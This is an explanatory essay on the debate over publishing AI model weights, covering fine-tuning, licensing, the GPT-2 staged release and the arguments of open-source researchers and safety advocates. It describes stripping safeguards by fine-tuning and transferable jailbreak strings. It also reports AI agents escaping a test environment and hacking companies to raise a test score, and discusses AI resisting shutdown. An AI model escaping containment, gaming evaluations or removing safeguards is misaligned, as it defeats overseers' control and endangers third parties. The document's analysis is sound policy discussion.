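# Open-source AI as strategic asset or security liability: the debate among open-source researchers, safety advocates and accelerationists

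## What it means to release a model's weights, and how the dispute began

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers set during training, instead of keeping them on private servers and selling access. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all released open-weight models. People often call the practice "open-source AI", though many in the open-source movement object to the name. Since 2019, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

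### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for each possible next word. During training, an algorithm runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) likens the weights to billions or trillions of numerical dials. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). They would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, but running the model takes a rack of expensive servers.

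Someone who uses a closed model never receives its weights, but sends requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return answers. The developer can log these exchanges, refuse requests or close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without an account. This keeps sensitive data, such as a clinic's patient notes, on those machines. Researchers can also record the model's intermediate numbers while it processes a question, change some of them and see what happens to the answer, which they can't do through a service that returns only text.

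The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. This takes far less computing power than the original training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists legal drafting, medical note-taking and work in neglected minority languages as uses. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Models refuse such tasks largely because of earlier fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning can undo the refusals. The separate filters that a company runs around its own service are not part of the weights. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they can see the training examples and turn customers away.

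Finally, the holder can pass the model on, with or without changes. On the day Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, Willison found seven companies selling access to it through one online marketplace.

Distillation can reproduce some of a model's ability without access to its weights. It means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Because it needs only outputs, it works to some degree on closed models, whose answers a rival can collect through the ordinary service. The resulting model only imitates the original's behaviour, and the developer can at least watch for attempts.

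Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their models, can remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it, run it and post it somewhere else. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user with one change on its servers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Products built on the old version keep the flaw until their makers switch. A company that holds a model back can still publish it a year later. Closed weights may also be stolen or leaked, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

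### Degrees of openness, and a quarrel over a name

Several arrangements lie between total secrecy and total openness. The table adapts a scale that Bengio and colleagues use. The example in its last row comes from OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of offices that manage open-source software inside companies and public bodies.

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
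| Nothing | No direct use | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app or website | Use the model through that app or website only | Midjourney v7 |
| A programming interface | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| A programming interface with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
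| Weights, code and data, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, code and data, without such limits | The same, for any purpose | Pythia (EleutherAI) |

Most of the argument about danger concerns the step from offering a model through a programming interface to making its weights downloadable, because the weights are enough to run and retrain the model. Releasing more than the weights, such as the training data, brings further benefits to science. Without the training data, researchers can measure what a model does but often cannot tell where it learned to do it. For this reason, James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University whom Krywko interviewed, advises organisations to be cautious about models whose origins they cannot examine.

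The term "open source" comes from software, where the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, has kept the standard definition for nearly three decades. When Meta released its language model Llama 2 in July 2023 and called it open source, the Initiative objected. Under its definition, an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of work, but Meta's licence restricted large commercial users. The Initiative wrote in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that the company had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

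A harder question than the licence was what counts as the source of a model. Programmers change a program by editing its source code, and a finished program is difficult to alter without that code. Weights do not fit this comparison well, because they are the finished product of training, yet anyone can alter them by fine-tuning without the original data. Someone who wants to know why the model came out as it did, or to rebuild it differently, also needs the data and the training code.

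On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (2024) answered with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, people must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the definition requires the developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

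Meta rejected the definition, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Others thought it too lax because it lets developers describe data they cannot share, such as patient records, instead of publishing it. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called this a gap that someone would eventually have to fill. Even so, few well-known commercial models meet the definition. According to OSPO Alliance, Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite do not, while Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, do.

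Moonshot AI has avoided the quarrel by calling Kimi K3 "open weight", and Willison credits the company for this. K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially. "Open-weight" is the accurate term for most of the models in dispute.

### Who is arguing

Open-source researchers, among them the volunteers who founded EleutherAI and the staff of Hugging Face, want people outside a few large companies to be able to study models and build on them. Safety advocates give priority to preventing catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it, and some of them fear human extinction. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good and that restraint is the greater danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out this view in his 2023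 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Opponents call safety advocates "doomers", a name that spread through the press after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Prospect, a British magazine, described the affair as a contest between doomers and accelerationists.

The groups overlap considerably. EleutherAI publishes models for anyone to download, but it wrote that safety research "was always a primary motivation" (EleutherAI, 2021), and it now works on safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. Companies with money at stake are on both sides. Many critics belong to none of the three groups. The columnist in Prospect, for example, thought both doomers and accelerationists were too focused on the far future, and wanted more attention to whose knowledge goes into the models and whose is left out.

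### The GPT-2 experiment

The dispute in its present form began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could continue a passage in plausible prose for a page or more. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a small version of the model with 124 million weights (117 million by its first count), about 8% of the full size.

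OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam or abusive and faked posts, dangers that were modest by later standards. It called withholding the weights an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. But withholding them would limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what it ought to publish. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the controversial decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to weigh the effects of what they released.

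In May 2019 OpenAI replaced the refusal with what it called a staged release. It would publish progressively larger versions, pausing after each to look for harm, while selected partners studied the unreleased ones. It released the second version, with 355 million weights, that month and the third, with 774 million, in August. OpenAI could not take back a version once it was published, so the pauses were its only chances to decide against releasing the next one.

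The partners' findings gave some grounds for worry. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model on writings from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but its own reached only about 95%.

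OpenAI published the full model anyway in November 2019. Readers had rated its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72, so the full release seemed to add little. After nine months, the company had also found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It cautioned that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model without its help.

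That quiet outcome is weak evidence about stronger models. GPT-2 usually needed several attempts to produce a good passage, and it sometimes wrote of fires burning under water. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such systems became more reliable. The episode is better evidence of how long one company can hold a technique back. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. None of them had yet published a full-size model, and Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had deliberately followed OpenAI's example. But between August and November others released larger language models, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published the full GPT-2. The delay had depended on restraint by every group able to build such a model, and it lasted a matter of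 months.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI on a public chat server to build an open equivalent. They believed that a handful of companies should not decide the technology's future alone.

Meta released the first Llama on 24 February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights online. Two United States senators wrote to Meta to complain. In July the company published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

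The disagreement became a public split that year. Time reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement in May that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that researchers from several laboratories had proposed in July that governments might license frontier models. Meta, progressives, libertarians and old-school liberals opposed such limits, in what the magazine called an unlikely coalition.

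In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. That August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). That same week, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026), OpenAI and Google joined an industry letter supporting open models, and Anthropic declined to sign.

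## The open-source researchers' case: shared capacity, lower barriers, public understanding

Researchers argued for open weights years before the largest companies signed a letter about it. They argue that publishing a model gives people outside a few laboratories the means to build and study AI, lowers the cost of entry for universities, small firms and poorer countries, and lets the public understand and check systems that affect them. Many fear what a handful of companies could do with a powerful technology that nobody else can examine, and this is their main answer to safety advocates.

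### Spreading the means to study AI

EleutherAI made an early and unusually full case for open release in *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021), while it was building its open equivalent of GPT-3. Its members considered AI safety one of the most important problems anyone could work on and defended release mainly on safety grounds.

EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be a much larger version of existing language models, with no major new idea behind it. If so, researchers could learn about the danger in advance by studying present models. GPT-3 already existed and no disaster had followed, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". But the most useful research required access to the weights. This included interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent.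 The models also had to be large, because some abilities become noticeable only with size. EleutherAI cited the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples.

By the same reasoning, EleutherAI would not have published a model of, say, a quadrillion weights, since "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". That number now looks too high as a limit, because Kimi K3 competes with the best closed models with less than a three-hundredth as many weights. The principle that a developer should not publish a model far beyond anything people have already studied has held up better.

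EleutherAI also thought that secrecy was futile. It attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release to the paper that described the model, because the paper showed that a simple method worked with enough spending, and well-funded groups could now build their own models. EleutherAI believed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do more than 99% of the harm. It saw no way to keep the technology from them, so it thought the best remaining course was to equip everyone else.

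Later estimates support part of this. According to *Publication decisions for large language models*, publishing GPT-3's training code would have brought EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B forward by about two months, with a plausible range of one to six. It would have saved Meta only about two weeks on OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, because Meta had more experienced staff. Keeping the code secret therefore did little to slow a rich company but did more to slow EleutherAI, whose model came out in early 2022 with about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. People without a computing cluster could not have built either model and had to wait for someone to publish weights. So the futility argument is strong for governments and large companies but weak for a lone criminal. EleutherAI could set lone criminals aside only by assuming that they cause very little of the harm, a belief it offered without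 evidence.

The danger people mentioned most at the time was machine-written propaganda, and EleutherAI doubted that withholding models would help prevent it. It compared language models to Photoshop and pointed out that nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning the program. It also suspected that companies liked withholding models because selling access cost them little and let them claim credit for safety.

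Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, built a copy of GPT-2 in 2019, but safety researchers persuaded him not to publish it. With GPT-3, he thought that cheap, convincing text would arrive whatever his group did. He said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that the group's biggest influence would be to let "low-resource users, especially academics" study the technology. Stella Biderman, also of EleutherAI, later told the United States Senate that withholding GPT-3 had stifled research into the abilities, limitations and biases of such models.

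### Lowering the cost of entry

The cost of training a frontier model has risen steeply. In 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, put the cost of GPT-4 at around $100 million. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) put the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Once a developer has paid this cost and published the weights, others can start from the finished model.

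Fine-tuning an existing model can take little hardware. In March 2024, Howard's research company, Answer.AI, released software that fine-tunes a model of 70 billion weights on a desktop computer with two gaming graphics cards, a machine that could not have trained such a model from scratch. Willison explained that the software stores the weights at reduced precision, which cuts the memory required to about 35 gigabytes, and then splits the model across the two cards, which hold 24 gigabytes each.

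Nathan Lambert supports open models partly because of who would earn the money. He helped build the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) until June 2026 and now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on frontier AI. In *Why I build open language models*, an October 2024 essay for his newsletter, Interconnects, he predicted that open models would move profits from large platforms to the firms that build products. He also expected them to let more people use AI and let organisations keep their data to themselves. Kahn (2025), in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*, reports that ten technology executives and investors asked governments for public datasets for non-profits and start-ups, and for incentives to develop smaller open models, before a summit in Paris in February 2025. They also hoped for AI that worked natively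 in many languages, which matters most to countries that large companies have little commercial reason to serve.

Legal terms can raise barriers to using or developing open models. In a May 2025 passage quoted by Willison, Lambert complained that the licences of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were much more restrictive than those of their Chinese counterparts, and that a company's IT department might reject Llama and Gemma as a result. Howard had a similar worry about liability. He wrote in April 2024 that if the law held developers responsible for whatever other people did with a general-purpose tool, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could afford to make one.

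Anyone who downloads an open model also has to run it. In April 2026, Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that serving a model with eight trillion weights would take about a hundred data-centre processors and cost roughly $10,000 a day. He was arguing that far fewer attackers could run such a model than could download it, but a university in a poor country would face the same cost. For anyone without a data centre, the lower-barriers argument therefore mostly supports small open models.

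A harder problem is who pays for the training. Yoav Artzi's July 2026 essay *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* accepts much of the case for openness, including that it reduces concentrated power and helps academic research. But Artzi thinks interests largely drive the debate and people overlook the money. Open-source software thrives on contributed labour, such as a programmer fixing a bug in an evening and sharing the fix for free, but nobody can contribute a training run that way.

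Open models therefore depend on patrons. Ai2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia to build open models for science, according to its *OMAI compute now live*. Lambert thought that Meta had published Llama to weaken its competitors and might stop at any time. He wrote in November 2026 that Nvidia has its own reason to pay, since it doesn't want to depend on a few giant customers who might design their own chips. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month, Lambert called it a major setback for open models in the United States, which suggests that the ecosystem is not very widely distributed. Huang was back in the job on 23 November, NPR reported.

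Lambert conceded in Interconnects in 2024 that open models don't democratise control, because few organisations have the resources to take part in making them. Everyone else gains the ability to see the decisions and adjust to them.

### Letting the public understand and check AI

In autumn 2023, as Britain prepared to host a summit on the dangers of frontier AI, a broad coalition signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories conceded that criminals could abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers could deploy them badly, but said the same was true of proprietary technology. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They argued that openness was a remedy for AI's risks, because public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer.

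They wanted open approaches to enable independent research into what AI can do and what harm it causes, allow public scrutiny that gives regulators better tools, and make entry easier for newcomers who want to build responsible AI. These goals closely match the researchers' three arguments.

Eventually, 1,821 people signed the statement, including the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, Biderman, digital ministers from France and Taiwan, Meta's Yann LeCun, and an investor from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. The signatories admitted that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models. They asked for "a spectrum of approaches" but did not say which models should be public or give examples of scrutiny making technology safer. The statement is good evidence that distrust of closed AI extended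 far beyond programmers, but it is a weak argument for publishing the weights of any particular frontier model.

Lambert argues that regulators with direct access to a model can scrutinize it without relying on the access a company chooses to arrange. Ai2, his former employer, argued in *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026) that weights are only part of what an outside investigator needs. Ai2 also publishes its training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the material published for Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is.

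The argument from public understanding supports fuller openness than most releases offer. A reader of Interconnects who had used Olmo in research pointed out that once Llama's weights were public, publishing Olmo as well gave criminals very little but made an enormous difference to researchers. Someone who opposes publishing frontier weights could still support complete openness for less capable models. This would rule out only the kinds of study that need the most capable models, though EleutherAI's point about size is the reason to think that loss matters.

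### Concentrated power as a danger in itself

Most of these arguments are about the usefulness of openness. Howard went further and argued that restricting access could destroy the society it was meant to protect. He had already co-written *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), whose theme was that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. In July 2023, he used that idea to argue against a specific proposal.

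Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. They worried that future models might, for example, let a non-expert make a biological weapon, though they did not think any model then in use had abilities this dangerous. They argued that such abilities could appear without warning, that developers would struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it was widely used, and that copies could spread quickly. They wanted governments to ensure that developers met safety standards and reported on their work. One option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps even to develop one. They suggested that developers hold off on open release until it appeared sufficiently safe, so that they could still withdraw a model on short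 notice.

Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insisted on that guarantee would end up letting the public use only a narrow service, while the developer's staff kept the full model. The staff could fine-tune it, examine its workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead would grow.

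Everyone who wants money or power now needs the full model too. Rich companies and governments can train one, and others can steal the weights or bribe someone to copy them. Howard expected the most powerful technology in history to end up with the very rich and the unscrupulous, leaving everyone else unable to defend themselves. He believed that such large differences in power end in violence. In the spirit of the Enlightenment, he preferred to ask, "What if everyone got access to the full power of AI?" He thought some people would use it to hurt others, but most would use it to create and protect.

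For the sake of argument, Howard accepted the safety advocates' premise that AI would become overwhelmingly powerful. If it levelled off instead, he thought, licensing would be an unnecessary nuisance that society could live with. But the premise also makes the misuse of a published model far more dangerous, and his answer depends on many well-meaning people being able to stop a few malicious ones who have the same tool.

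He wanted governments to regulate how people use models, especially in fields such as medicine, and to hold users liable for harm. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. If desktop DNA printers could make dangerous pathogens, he thought society should secure the printers, which he considered a smaller and less invasive job than restricting the world's computers.

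Howard wrote that the regulation paper had failed to address "one huge, gaping problem", the imbalance of power between people with full access to AI and people without. In a footnote he added that he had not seen anyone else address it. His criticism was too strong, because Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge near the end of their paper that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. They also warn that governments might abuse the power to restrict AI and that industry might capture its regulator.

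One of the lead authors, Cullen O'Keefe, made this point later on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many safety advocates use. He said that page 31 of the paper acknowledged each of Howard's major arguments, and he objected to Howard's references to "elite panic" and the counter-Enlightenment. But he thought the essay had done good overall by making people think about the trade-offs, and he agreed that he and his co-authors should have said more about centralisation. He believed Howard was angry because he found licensing morally outrageous, and that a better-worded paper would not have changed that. Despite the disagreement, O'Keefe and his co-authors had thanked Howard for feedback on the paper, and Howard had thanked one of them, Yonadav Shavit, for helping him strengthen his critique.

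O'Keefe is right that the paper mentions the problem, but the remedy it offers is slight. Anderljung and colleagues suggest powers to stop companies abusing their dominance, and public support for wide access to AI systems "deemed to be low risk". Howard was concerned about who holds the most powerful systems, and access to low-risk ones would not change that.

Howard's position also has a gap. O'Keefe recalled a seminar where Howard was asked whether he would still publish a system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than the right to vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. O'Keefe thought this belief was perfectly reasonable, but it left open what to do if Howard was wrong.

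Two of Howard's supporting claims have also weakened since 2023. He argued that limits on computing power were unenforceable because volunteers could link their gaming machines to train large models, so enforcing them would require surveillance of every home computer. But the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from well-funded companies with data centres, which is closer to what Anderljung and colleagues assumed. He also told regulators they had time, citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. By June 2026 he was discussing self-improving AI as a current policy question.

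His central worry soon had a concrete example. In June 2026 Anthropic was criticized for a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. The company reversed course. Howard objected, in a thread that Willison quoted, that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thought the content of the decision mattered less than the fact that Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

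The cost of training, rather than any licensing law, had already left the frontier to a few companies. Konwinski concludes that defeating a licensing bill would not be enough to open it up again. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons, funded by public, philanthropic and corporate money, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and models. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but he hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas those laboratories had overlooked.

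Konwinski argues that openness improves safety because engineers make systems safe by finding and correcting errors, which they do best when many people can look. His examples include medicine and aviation, which have a strong culture of open criticism. But regulators in both fields also approve a new drug or aircraft before the public may use it. These examples support his call for wider research access better than they support release without prior checks.

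### How far they would go

Lambert's aims differ from those of accelerationists, though open-source researchers are sometimes mistaken for them because both groups oppose broad restrictions on publishing weights. He described his work at Ai2 as speeding up the science of language models so that academics and regulators could keep up with the companies selling them. In a 2026 interview with Turing Post, he called open models the engine of the next ten years of AI research, though he did not expect them to catch up with closed ones. He most wants open models to bring about diffusion, the spread of AI use through the economy and society, and he would accept slower progress at the frontier in exchange.

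Howard is harder to classify. In the same June 2026 thread, he said that nobody should try to slow down AI's self-improvement and that developers should "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". An accelerationist could agree with both statements, but Howard's reason is the balance of power. He added that a company that sincerely wanted to slow things down should bar itself from using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

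The researchers differ most over whether any model is too dangerous to publish. Lambert's answer has come to depend on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave only a few partners access. Commentators warned about what would follow when an open-weight equivalent appeared. Lambert replied in Interconnects that people had raised similar alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that a general ban would only hand the technology to another country. He also argued that the world could not rely on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. But he granted that hacking might be a red line for open release, and he called a lag of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it left time to see what a new ability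 could do before everyone had it.

Lambert expected the best open models to fall further behind closed ones. Three months later Kimi K3 arrived, and in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* he estimated that the lag had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. He still thought that releasing an open-weight Mythos that day would do relatively minor harm. But he also wrote that an open-weight model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks, and that it was much safer for closed models to stay several months ahead.

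This puts Lambert close to the EleutherAI of 2021 and some way from Howard, who in 2023 wanted everyone to have the full power of AI and saw a lead held by a few companies as the danger. But Lambert relies on a lag that no institution maintains. It exists because the companies that publish weights have so far been a little behind, and Moonshot AI is trying hard to catch up. Lambert proposes an urgent programme to give governments and other independent bodies the means to test models themselves. He points out that a model's makers currently gain by exaggerating its abilities, while their competitors gain by exaggerating its risks.

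## The safety advocates' case: a release that cannot be taken back

The capability lag that Lambert values gives people time to study a new ability. Safety advocates want somebody to be able to act on the findings. If the ability turns out to be dangerous, the last chance to keep it from the public is before a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it.

Few safety advocates object to open-weight models in general. They argue that developers should not publish the weights of models above some level of ability. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023), a group of more than 20 researchers led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI made an early and unusually full case for this. They agreed that open release had brought substantial net benefits in software and in most AI, but they expected some models in the near future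 to be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

### From growing ability to a limit on release

Models keep gaining abilities, and safety advocates expect some of these to be dangerous if misused. Seger and colleagues worried most about models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon or help an attacker disable critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 were probably not yet that capable. But they cited Anthropic, which had tested its own model with biosecurity experts and thought models might be able to give serious help with biological misuse in two or three years. Developers had also discovered some abilities only after release, so they could release a dangerous model without knowing it.

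Seger and colleagues wrote about "highly capable" models instead of frontier models because the frontier moves. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models have overtaken it. A lag gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't make the model any less capable of harm when it arrives.

Anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards. In the simplest case Seger and colleagues described, a user could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Trained refusals take more work to remove, but in 2023 no method could reliably prevent their removal. Publishing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and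 Anthropic's Claude.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that nobody can cut off an attacker who uses an open model, because people can download it anonymously. The essay describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and argues that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI that makes killing easier. This challenges EleutherAI's belief that the most dangerous 1% do nearly all the harm, because someone who is harmless today for lack of skill could join that 1% with a model's help.

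Running a model also costs far less than training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but at most six cents to answer a 750-word prompt. An attacker looking for one critical flaw might need only a few answers. The largest models of 2026 require much more hardware, as Lambert pointed out, so cost still shuts out many would-be attackers. But it will shut out fewer as chips get cheaper and software more efficient.

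Because release is permanent, a developer has to consider the risks in advance. When a software company finds a flaw, it sends out a patch, and users generally want it because the flaw endangers them. But a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and people who were using that ability, especially attackers, have a reason to keep the old version.

If these premises hold, the harm from publishing will at some point outweigh the benefit. A developer in doubt should wait, because it can publish a model later but cannot withdraw one it has already published. The argument does not settle where that point lies, which depends on how much a release adds to what attackers could already do and on whether it helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that attackers would gain more as models improved. They also thought that a model too dangerous to publish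 at first might become safe once society had built up its defences.

### Misuse by people and loss of control of the AI

So far the argument has been about misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Many safety advocates are more afraid of loss of control, in which an AI pursues its own aims and people cannot stop it, and the argument for that danger rests on different premises.

| | Misuse by people | Loss of control of the AI |
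|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Give someone the means to cause great harm | Act on its own and resist shutdown |
| Where the harmful aim comes from | Somebody who has the weights | The AI itself, though nobody intended it |
| Why safeguards fail | Somebody removes them | Nobody yet knows how to make an AI's aims reliably safe |
| Why permanence matters | Attackers keep their copies | Nobody can find and shut down every copy |
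| What closed weights achieve | They keep the model from most attackers, unless someone steals it | They help only if the developer can control the model |

The last row is the weak point in any argument that the risk of losing control of AI justifies closed weights. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking ability. The weights of the model involved were closed, which did not prevent the escape but did leave one company able to respond. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No single company could have stopped every copy of the model if thousands of strangers had held them.

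Scott Alexander, a blogger who counts himself among the safety advocates, discussed the two dangers separately in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026. He wrote that nobody yet knows how to align AI, or make its aims reliably match what people want, so the large companies have nothing under control that hobbyists could ruin. If the companies did solve alignment, he thought their lead would limit the danger, because their safe systems would have about six months to warn people and prepare before a dangerous open-weight model caught up. Six months may be generous, since Lambert's estimate in July was shorter. The argument also assumes that the leading companies' systems are safe by then.

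*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post by a safety researcher, estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year "in expectation". The figure is one researcher's guess, and because it is an average over possible outcomes, it could reflect a small chance of an enormous attack. Yet the post treats AI takeover as the larger danger and suggests that open-weight models could reduce it by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of what AI can do. Someone who accepts both judgements has a strong reason to keep such a model from attackers but also some reason to publish it.

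### What Hinton and Bengio have said

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose neural network research underpins modern AI, are probably the best-known scientists to warn about both dangers. Hinton has been much harsher than Bengio about open weights.

On 9 February 2024, at a conference in Toronto, Hinton compared publishing big models to letting people buy nuclear weapons "at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reported that he believed economic incentives had become too strong for anyone to slow AI down, so he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, though Bengio had. Instead, he urged regulators to keep large models closed.

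Hinton repeated the criticism on 6 December 2024, just before he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he called the release of large models' weights "crazy", because people could fine-tune them for cyberattacks or to design something like Covid. He raised this only as a danger of misuse; when he discussed AI taking over, he asked for basic research on how people could stay in control and did not mention weights. He also said that designing such a virus would "soon" be relatively easy, so he was condemning releases that came before the danger he described. He could have argued that developers should drop the habit before it became dangerous, but he did not do so in the interview.

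Bengio has been more divided. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he rejected the claim that publishing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would solve the problems it creates. But in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that open weights were "not a black and white thing". His own group used the leading open models for safety research, and he thought that publishing them helped to share power. He also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which lists 16 unsolved technical problems and calls for more openness about research methods and safety tests. These positions are consistent if the danger comes from future models far more capable than the ones his group was using.

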